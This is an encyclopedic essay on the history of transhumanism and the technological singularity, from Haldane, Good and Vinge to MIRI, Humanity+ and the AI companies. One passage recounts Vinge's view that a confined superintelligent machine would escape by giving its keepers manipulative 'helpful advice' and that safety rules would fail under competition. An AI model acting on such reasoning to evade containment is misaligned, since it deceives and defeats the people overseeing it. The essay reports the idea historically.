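# Transhumanism and the technological singularity

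## What transhumanism and the singularity are

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing, disease and the present range of human intelligence. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which greater-than-human intelligence drives changes that humans cannot foresee or control. Many writers hold both ideas, but transhumanism is mostly a claim about what would be good, while the singularity is a forecast.

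Neither transhumanism nor belief in the singularity implies the other. A person can want drugs that slow ageing and implants that sharpen memory, yet expect them to arrive one by one over centuries. Max More, the philosopher who defined modern transhumanism, writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that it "says much about goals but nothing about specific means or schedules". The *Transhumanist FAQ* from Extropy Institute, the first explicitly transhumanist organisation, acknowledges that some transhumanists do not find the singularity a useful notion. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), reports that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others thought that progress in artificial intelligence would probably never bring very sudden and dramatic change.

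A person can also be convinced that machines will soon outthink humanity without being a transhumanist, and can regard this as a catastrophe. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who named the singularity, expected it within decades but had grave doubts about whether it would be good.

Transhumanism and the singularity are not entirely separate, though. More concedes that transhumanism depends on generally expecting technology to keep advancing, and that nobody can be a transhumanist while believing humanity is doomed to disaster. By that standard, someone certain that a singularity will kill everyone could not be a transhumanist.

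Transhumanists use "posthuman" for a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Bostrom uses "transhuman" for a moderately enhanced person, between present humans and posthumans. "Morphological freedom" is a person's claimed right to change, or not to change, their own body and mind. "Mind uploading" means copying or transferring a mind from the brain to a computer. Most transhumanists think uploading is possible in principle because they are functionalists, who believe that a mind consists in what its parts do, whatever the parts are made of. More argues that the same mind and personality might persist if synthetic parts that did the same work gradually replaced a person's neurons. Transhumanists call their opponents "bioconservatives", people who reject radical enhancement in order to protect human nature, dignity or equality.

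### Transhumanism from Haldane to More

People have wished to escape ageing and death since ancient times, but the idea that laboratory science might make this possible took its modern form in Britain between the wars. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*. As Bostrom recounts, Haldane predicted a wealthier society in which genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, and artificial wombs would be common. Haldane also expected disgust, writing that people had greeted every great physical invention as a blasphemy and would see every biological one as a perversion. The essay became a bestseller. Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* (1924), arguing that without more kindliness in the world, new powers would mainly help people harm one another.

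Haldane had written about heredity and birth. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal also imagined bionic implants, space colonies, and minds improved through psychology and social science.

Neither man called this transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, used the word as the title of an essay in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). He wrote that humanity was now in charge of evolution on Earth, like a managing director appointed without being asked, and could not refuse the job. He thought the human species could transcend itself as a whole, not just through a few exceptional individuals. He summed up the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

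Huxley's interest in directing evolution extended to eugenics, and he presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to doc.surf's *Julian Huxley*, a wiki-style biography. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children, and in many countries the state did this by force. Bostrom writes that American authorities sterilised some 64,000 people against their will between 1907 and 1963, and that left-leaning progressives as well as racists supported such ideas. Huxley became the society's president more than a decade after the Nazi murders had discredited the movement. Philosophy for Life's *The early transhumanists*, part of a history of the overlap between eugenics and New Age spirituality, traces Huxley's creed to the 1920s, when he was looking for a new religion of humanity based on science and evolution.

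More says that he independently coined the modern sense of the word in a 1990 essay, "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". He uses it for philosophies of life that seek to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form" through science and technology, guided by life-promoting values. According to Extropy Institute, this differs from Huxley's version because Huxley's man remains man, while More's human being becomes posthuman. More also describes older humanism as relying on education and culture to improve human nature, whereas transhumanists want to apply technology to the biological inheritance itself.

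The contrast in aims is slightly overstated. Huxley also wrote that once enough people believed in transhumanism, the species would be on the threshold of a wholly different kind of existence, and Extropy Institute admits that he alluded to a new species. He and More differ more clearly over who decides, since Huxley spoke of the species as a whole and More of individuals who direct their own lives. More writes that it would violate his principles for a ruling elite to force enhancements on people. This breaks with state eugenics, but it leaves open what pressure people would face once their neighbours and rivals had enhanced themselves.

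### The singularity from von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does when *x* reaches zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if history were heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not mention thinking machines in this account, and Vinge later judged that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

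The machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good had the main idea by 1959, when he said in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. Another version, from Good (1962), starts from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Its builders would work up to the level of a "baby Newton", teach the machine how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. As premises and conclusion, it runs like this:

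1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again.
5. Therefore, once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

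The third step is the one that needs defending, because it is not obvious that a machine better than people at design could improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defends this step in *The Singularity*. He argues that such a machine can design something more intelligent than the best machine people could make. Since people made this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to each successor.

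This implies that machine intelligence would keep rising, but not that it would explode. If each generation of machines gained half as much intelligence as the one before, intelligence would rise forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain. Good's conclusion therefore also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and much of the later dispute is about whether that is true.

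Chalmers restates the argument more cautiously. He argues that human-level AI will exist within centuries, that AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will come after that. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which a critic may deny. It does not assume that machines can be conscious. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had any experiences.

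Chalmers also distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level machines take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but not a very large increase. Either explosion could happen without the other, since machines might get faster without becoming more intelligent, or become more intelligent at a constant speed.

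Good had both hopes and fears about ultraintelligent machines. He wrote that people would not need to invent anything else after the first one, provided that it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Bostrom and Chalmers both end their quotations just before that condition. In his 1959 lecture, Good had said that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or humanity intend. Yet the abstract of Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

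Vinge first used "singularity" in this sense in a 1983 magazine piece. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, spread the term. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Later writers describe this as a merger of humans and machines. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Only the first route is an AI project in the usual sense, and the last two are forms of transhumanist enhancement.

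Vinge argued that prediction should fail after that point because superhuman minds could differ from ours in both speed and quality of thought. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests at much higher speeds would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, and asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts would ever add up to one human insight. A human trying to forecast a world shaped by strongly superhuman minds is in roughly the dog's position. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had already noticed this difficulty as "an opaque wall across the future".

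This argument by analogy probably proves less than Vinge wanted. A dog can predict that its owner will feed it, even though it cannot predict what its owner will say. Similarly, some facts about the future may be easier to predict than others, even if people cannot foresee a superior mind's methods.

Vinge was far gloomier about the singularity than his reputation suggests. He asked how bad the posthuman era might be and answered "pretty bad". One possibility was human extinction, which philosophers now class as an existential risk, a term that also covers the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Another, perhaps worse, was that greater minds would keep human-equivalent ones as components inside their devices, much as people now use animals.

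He did not think that anyone could keep a superintelligent machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that let it escape. Built-in rules would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build less restricted ones. He thought the same competition would prevent governments from stopping the work, so a singularity would happen if it was possible.

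Vinge had hoped that enhancing humans would be safer than building AI, but he could not convince himself that it would be. An early reader objected that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved a taste for deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. Even the best case troubled him, because an immortal mind that never grew would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, and one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

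### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" to mean several incompatible things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools in a blog post for the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
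| Event horizon (or prediction horizon) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything after such minds exist |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away to superintelligence at the pace of transistors rather than neurons |

Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of the second school, and Good and himself as advocates of the third. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the first. In a passage hosted on a UC Riverside mathematics page, Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He calls someone a "singularitarian" if they understand this and have reflected on what it means for their own life. Others use the word for people who work to bring about a good singularity.

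Yudkowsky argues that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The curve is evidence for accelerating change, but it measures how quickly human engineers have improved chips. Once superhuman machines do the engineering, that pace no longer applies, and if the intelligence explosion is real, progress should be much faster than the curve predicts. If the event-horizon school is right, the forecaster cannot describe 2099 at all. Anyone who offers a chart of chip speeds as proof of a singularity therefore has to say which kind they mean, because the chart directly supports only accelerating change.

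In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of "singularity" in use, including Yudkowsky's three. Four others are technology that improves itself, the mere emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of social or biological organisation, and a crisis caused by growing complexity. One of the remaining two is nearly the opposite of the popular idea, since it places the singularity at the point on an S-shaped curve where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. Sandberg (2013) republished the survey in an anthology of transhumanist writing.

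The ninth is literal infinity, and a simple equation shows how it differs from the others. Let *X* be the stock of knowledge, growing at the rate d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ, where *g* is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, so *X* doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, *X* becomes infinite at a definite moment, which mathematicians call a singularity. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think real progress could do this, so critics who dismiss the whole idea of the singularity as unphysical are attacking a claim that hardly anyone makes. The equation also shows a weakness in the accelerating-change school. An exponential curve looks the same at every date apart from its scale, so someone who expects only exponential growth has no particular event to call the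 singularity and must borrow one from another school.

### What the singularity added to transhumanism

Transhumanism on its own includes no date for the posthuman future. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Such dates put that future within readers' lifetimes, which changed what it made sense for them to do at the time.

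The singularity also gave transhumanists a cause to work for. Max More lists many technologies that matter to transhumanists, from regenerative medicine and genetic engineering to nanotechnology, without ranking any above the rest. In Good's argument, superintelligent machines take priority over all other inventions because people would hand them every remaining problem of science and technology. On that view, superintelligence would deliver a cure for ageing along the way, and a transhumanist with limited money and time should perhaps put them into AI rather than biology. Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence left a role for enhanced humans, but he noticed that people who talked of creating superhuman minds were usually thinking of an AI project.

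The largest change was from many individual choices to one collective event. Under morphological freedom, each person decides about their own body, and someone who refuses an implant can go on living much as before. Nobody can refuse a singularity in that way, because it changes the world everyone lives in. In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, he hoped that people who stayed unaltered would receive "benign treatment" from their successors, who might even let them appear to be in charge.

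## How the idea of a singularity shaped futurist movements

Transhumanists organised before many of them took much interest in the singularity. The first recruits mostly hoped to avoid dying, and for about a decade the singularity was one topic among many on their mailing list. Around 2000, a few of them decided to bring the singularity about. Their effort attracted donors and new recruits, but it also shifted attention from ageing to AI and started a quarrel that eventually divided the movement.

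### The extropians

The anthropologist Abou Farman argues in *Transhumanism* (2022) that the core of the movement grew out of cryonics. Cryonicists freeze people soon after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who had started thinking about death while recovering from war wounds, made the case for this in *The Prospect of Immortality* in the 1960s. He went on Johnny Carson's television show, and the book came out in 11 languages, but hardly anyone volunteered to be frozen. The few supporters included biologists, space enthusiasts, science-fiction writers and computer scientists. Farman thinks cryonics attracted them because it combined the prospect of defeating death with something practical to do.

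A second circle formed in Los Angeles around Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 and taught at UCLA. Max More moved there from Britain for a doctorate, and in 1988 he and a collaborator known as Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy*, a title meant as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of physical systems to run down. In 1992 they set up Extropy Institute, which organised conferences and ran an email list. Most extropians were libertarians, and some wanted no state at all. They expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, to give people indefinite lifespans and let them upload their minds, and they blamed government regulation for the delay.

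The email list had only about 100 people on it, according to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, and three forerunners of cryptocurrency, Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai. The list also included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the organisations that took transhumanism in two different directions.

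In 1991 an extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. A person could fit this definition without doing anything, and extropians could look forward to a singularity much as they looked forward to space settlement.

Meanwhile, the best-known books about machines overtaking people drew little on the transhumanist movement. From the mid-1980s, Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler argued that artificial intelligence would take over from humanity, and that people might live on inside computers. Before the early 2000s they seldom if ever mentioned transhumanists in print, even though Moravec was on the extropian list. They also wrote little about the diets, smart drugs and cryonic storage that occupied transhumanists day to day. The two bodies of thought had largely separate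 origins, and the list was one place where readers combined them.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky gave Mark Plus's word "singularitarian" a more demanding meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he wrote around 2000, defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks that a singularity is possible, that it would be a natural event and a good one, and that people should work towards it. Kurzweil's later definition is looser, and both are still in use. Yudkowsky needed an organisation to do the work that his definition called for.

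Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states in its history that the founders' goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". They also began developing a programming language called Flare, which *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes as an aid to creating a superhuman AI. Within a few years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute turned from hastening the singularity to making it safe.

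The institute still used the singularity to raise money after its aim changed. Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, moved it to the San Francisco Bay Area, started the annual Singularity Summit, and won the support of Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that Thiel helped pay for the Summit, which began in 2006 in cooperation with Stanford University. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first one as a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. The Summit let a small institute present its concerns to technologists and investors. The institute did not become rich, however, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

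Yudkowsky found most of his later recruits through a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which he began in 2006 and which led to the community website LessWrong. MIRI describes this work as part of his effort to build a research field. Someone could come to LessWrong out of curiosity about probability or cognitive bias, with no interest in cryonics, and become convinced that AI was the most important problem in the world. This gave the institute followers who had not already been transhumanists.

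In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to Singularity University, and a month later it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had launched Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California, with Google among its sponsors. It sold courses, conferences and advice to executives and company founders, some of whom paid tens of thousands of dollars to attend, and was never a university in the ordinary sense. Little of what it sold concerned an intelligence explosion. The sale suggests that by 2012 the word "singularity" was worth more to a business that taught entrepreneurs about fast-moving technology than to researchers who wanted other scientists to take them seriously.

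The renamed institute also found different donors. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Thiel had supported an institute with "singularity" in its name, but the later donors were funding work to prevent a catastrophe and did not have to believe in a singularity by any particular date.

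Bostrom made a similar move at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. He had published a paper classifying existential risks in 2001, and the institute set up a programme on global catastrophes. *Timeline of AI safety* lists it with the Singularity Institute among the first AI safety organisations. It describes the field as having close ties to transhumanism from 2000 to 2012, with Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as key funders. The university closed the institute in April 2024, after the philosophy faculty had for several years stopped it from hiring and raising funds.

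### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce in 1998. Extropy Institute lasted into the 2000s, so the two organisations existed side by side for several years. This conflicts with Farman's account that the association grew out of the institute's dissolution. The association sought academic respectability, and it published a journal, held conferences called Transvision and adopted a Transhumanist Declaration.

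The association gave the singularity no special place. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reprints Bostrom's 2002 list of what he saw as the core values of transhumanism. The central value is the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living, and its basic conditions are global security, technological progress and wide access. Machine intelligence appears only once, under the heading of getting smarter, alongside individual and collective improvement. This made the association easier for outsiders to join, but it probably also led people who wanted an urgent cause to turn to the singularitarians.

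Politics divided the members as well. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) finds two liberal positions among recent transhumanists. Extropians such as More reject state sovereignty and trust markets, whereas Bostrom favours global control of dangerous technology through a mixture of state and market regulation. The association's executive director, the sociologist James Hughes, stood to the left of both. He had been active for years in the Democratic Socialists of America, and in 2006 he had to defend himself on the extropians' mailing list. His *Politics of the WTA* called the charge that the association was socialist "simply incomprehensible". He and Bostrom had founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2004 or 2005 (accounts differ). It became the main organisation for technoprogressives, who want enhancement and automation under democratic control.

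The idea of a singularity made this political quarrel harder to settle. If technology advances by its own momentum, governments have little to contribute, and a few programmers who give the first superintelligence the right aims may matter more than any law. Libertarians can welcome this view, but for people campaigning for public funding of medical enhancements, it gives donors a reason to spend their money elsewhere.

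In 2009, the year the association renamed itself Humanity+, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned for seats on its board. Hughes accused them of pushing out the left and of using Thiel's money to dominate the wider movement. He was on the losing side, so his account may be biased. It is hard to tell how far the idea of a singularity caused the split, since the same people also disagreed about taxes, regulation and health care, and the financial crisis had just sharpened those disagreements.

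The Extropy Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute no longer exist. MIRI is still active in 2026. Humanity+, the IEET and Singularity University were still running in the mid-2020s, but it is uncertain whether all three remain active.

### What members believed

The association surveyed its members three times between 2003 and 2007. More than 1,100 people answered the first two surveys, 45% of them in the United States, which according to Hughes roughly matched the membership. But the respondents were volunteers, and most members did not answer if the association was earlier close to its 2007 size of around 5,000. The results are therefore better evidence about committed transhumanists than about everyone who sympathised with the idea.

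Hughes set out partly to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. In 2005, 95% agreed that people have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities, 92% thought it would be good if people became many times more intelligent, and 80% thought it would be good to live for hundreds of years or longer. Seventy-eight percent said they would consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person. Hughes reports that 96% of respondents agreed with at least half of the ten statements, but this shows little because he had picked the statements on which the same respondents agreed most. It is more revealing that none of the ten mentions a singularity.

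Of the 2005 respondents, 62% were atheists, agnostics, secular humanists or held some other non-theistic philosophy. Another 24% called themselves religious or spiritual, and the rest gave other answers or did not know. Of all respondents, 93% expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Religious transhumanists had their own organisations, including a Mormon association that incorporated in Utah in 2006.

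Across the surveys, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by about two to one, and in 2007 16% chose the label "technoprogressive". Farman nevertheless describes free-market individualism as the dominant tendency in Silicon Valley transhumanism. Both can be right, because Farman is writing about power and capital, while Hughes was counting members. If so, Hughes's complaint about the 2009 board has some merit, since a libertarian leadership would have been well to the right of the membership.

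Belief in a singularity is much harder to measure, since each pollster used a different wording and a different audience.

| Survey | Who answered | Expectation or support |
|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2007 | Members who chose to respond, 90% of them male | Almost a third expected "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change" by 2040 |
| Terasem, 2012 | 818 people, in a web poll open for nine days | More than half expected accelerating progress followed by a singularity |
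| IEET, 2013 | The institute's own audience | Almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism, a quarter only transhumanism, a third neither |

The first row comes from *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a critique written for an organisation that opposes much human genetic enhancement. Reynolds takes "cataclysmic" to mean disastrous and concludes that many transhumanists were happy to promote technologies they expected to end badly. This may be true of some respondents, but others may have ticked the box because they expected change to be sudden and very large. Because the question combined three adjectives, the answers cannot distinguish the two groups. Reynolds also notes that only 46% thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society, and infers that a majority expected serious conflict. But people who did not agree may have been unsure.

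The table's apparent rise in belief between 2007 and 2012 could be due entirely to the different wording of the questions. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported a poll that anyone could fill in online, and its question did not require the predicted change to be abrupt or to arrive by 2040.

The IEET's poll shows how much the wording matters. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) reports that only 52% of those who supported singularitarianism expected emerging technologies to cause abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31% of everyone else. Hughes admits that it is unclear what the supporters meant by a singularity. The three groups in the table also add up to nearly all respondents, so almost everyone in this audience who supported singularitarianism also supported transhumanism.

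The poll also found support for singularitarianism on the left, which complicates the view that it is a libertarian creed. Among radical leftists, 58% supported it, compared with 45% of other respondents, although 40% of technoprogressives were indifferent or opposed. Hughes suggests that the revolutionary left has long been attracted to the idea of a sudden break with the existing order. The respondents came from the audience of a left-leaning institute, so the poll is weak evidence of how common such support was among leftists elsewhere.

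### The history that insiders tell

The best-known histories of transhumanism were written by people who led the movement. Bostrom's begins with burial rites and the ancient search for immortality and continues through the Renaissance to the present. This account presents transhumanism as the latest form of a permanent human longing, and the singularity as the point at which technology might satisfy it. It makes the movement look older and more unified than historians have found it to be.

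Bell and Taillandier start after the First World War, with J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, and identify three breaks between that period and the present. The first is political. Haldane and Bernal were socialists who thought that transforming humanity required abolishing capitalism, but the dominant transhumanists today are liberals of various kinds, and most accept capitalism. Second, the centre of transhumanism moved from Britain to the United States. Third, computing and AI joined biology among the technologies transhumanists placed their hopes in. The idea of a singularity belongs to this third change and would have meant little to Haldane, who expected biologists to remake life.

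Bell and Taillandier also acknowledge continuities. Most of the transhumanists they study believe that changing human nature will achieve more than redesigning institutions, assign leadership to a scientific or economic elite, and want humanity or its successors to spread into space. Farman adds that Julian Huxley opened his 1957 essay with the universe becoming conscious of itself through a few human beings. Kurzweil inherited this sense of cosmic purpose from Huxley, but not his method. Huxley sought transcendence through "techniques of spiritual development" and did not mention machines.

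Even within the American movement, people disagreed about how the future would arrive. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied writings on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onwards. She found three conceptions of what drives history: the unlimited liberty of individuals to remake themselves, the market's capacity to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. These partly conflict, since someone who trusts the market should not want a central authority to decide how the first superintelligence behaves, whereas someone adding up the interests of all future people might insist on it. The later split between libertarians and advocates of regulation therefore had roots in their different ideas of a good transition.

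*Timeline of transhumanism* records uses of the word "transhumanism" by the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall in 1940 and by Huxley in 1951, both earlier than the 1957 Huxley essay that insiders usually credit. Neither use led to an organisation. One formed four decades later, with the help of a magazine and an email list.

### Links to the AI companies

Bell and Taillandier note that OpenAI and DeepMind now pursue artificial general intelligence, a long-standing transhumanist ambition. This shared aim does not show that transhumanism led to the companies' founding, because AI researchers had wanted to build generally intelligent machines since the 1950s. The evidence for more direct links varies in quality.

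Thiel's support for the Singularity Institute and its Summit and his later investment in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, are documented. The connection between the two is less certain. Journalists have reported that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Thiel around the 2010 Summit and that he invested soon afterwards. This account relies largely on participants' memories, but it is plausible because few audiences took smarter-than-human AI seriously in 2010. The claim that DeepMind would have struggled to raise money without the Summit is an inference.

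In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but the remark may have been partly a tease, because Yudkowsky had spent years warning against this kind of work. If the remark is true, the people who worried most about a badly made superintelligence helped persuade others to try to build superintelligence.

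In June 2025 Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started, but that people would experience it as a series of manageable steps, each of which would soon seem routine. The vocabulary comes from Vinge and the singularitarians, but its meaning has changed considerably. For Vinge the event horizon was the point beyond which nobody could foresee events, yet Altman went on to predict what AI systems and robots would be able to do in 2026 and 2027. The essay shows that the head of a leading AI company found the movement's language useful. That the movement's ideas also guided the company's decisions can only be inferred, and commercial competition could explain most of those decisions equally well.

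By November 2026, the word "singularity" no longer needed much explanation for a business audience. *Fortune* ran a package called "Welcome to the Singularity", in which the editors asked whether the AI singularity had begun. One article, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), collects remarks from six people, including Altman, Kurzweil, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Microsoft AI's chief executive Mustafa Suleyman. It groups the remarks under three questions: whether people can align AI with human values, whether they can or should merge their brains with it, and whether it will ever be conscious. None of the questions is about whether or when machines will design better machines. None of the six, including Kurzweil, uses the word "singularity" in the printed remarks.

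## The case for merging with machines

Transhumanists want people to live longer and think better, and a singularity in which only machines improve, as in Good's intelligence explosion, would give them little of that. Advocates of merger propose that people join the machines, at first through implants that connect brains to computers and eventually through uploading. The greater-than-human minds of the future would then include people alive today, and transhumanism would succeed through the singularity.

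### Kurzweil's argument

Ray Kurzweil argued for merging with machines in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He starts from the brain's shortcomings. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and electronic signals at up to 300 million. Kurzweil therefore infers that an electronic counterpart of a brain would think thousands to millions of times faster, as Agar (2011) recounts in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Brains also wear out and cannot be replaced. Kurzweil hoped that people with nonbiological minds could back themselves up and so escape most causes of death, as Weir (2024) notes in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*.

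Kurzweil also thinks tools have always been part of being human. In his November 2026 statement in Fortune, he said that people expanded who they were when they put language into a machine, since the machine "did not come from Mars". He defined humans as beings that expand how they think. He advises Subsense, a company that develops brain interfaces, so he has a professional stake in the idea.

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) discusses Otto, an imaginary man whom the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook functions as his memory, it is part of his mind even though it is outside his head. On this view, an implant only moves part of the mind to a more convenient place.

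Kurzweil expects most people to merge with machines gradually, as implants take over more and more of their thinking. His 2024 book describes tiny robots that would link the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects that nobody would have to choose between being a human and being a machine at any stage, and that the resulting intelligence would still represent human civilisation. He dates the singularity to 2045.

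The comparison with tools supports adding things to a brain much better than it supports replacing the brain. Otto would be badly off without his notebook, but he would still exist, whereas someone who has given up their brain has nothing to go back to if the replacement fails. Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which stays the same while the water constantly changes. He says that even neurons change all their molecules within a month. That is an overstatement, since the DNA in most neurons lasts for life, but people clearly survive the replacement of much of their matter.

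Peter Thiel's ambitions concern the body more than the brain. In *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Interesting Times*, Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should continue. According to the Colson Center's *Transhumanism Is a Christian Heresy and a False Gospel*, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then complained that present efforts to alter the body are too modest, because he wants people to be able to remake their hearts and minds as well as their "whole body". CBMW (2025), an evangelical organisation, quotes him as adding that transhumanism is also too timid by the standards of orthodox Christianity, because it changes the body but not the soul. Thiel shares the wish to exceed biological limits, but he gives no reason in these remarks for joining brains to AI.

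### Whether merger prevents displacement

Some people favour merger mainly because they fear that AI will otherwise displace them. In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that people would build superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first. He expected conflict if humans and AI both wanted to be the dominant species, because only one could be. He therefore wanted everyone on one team and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humanity might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

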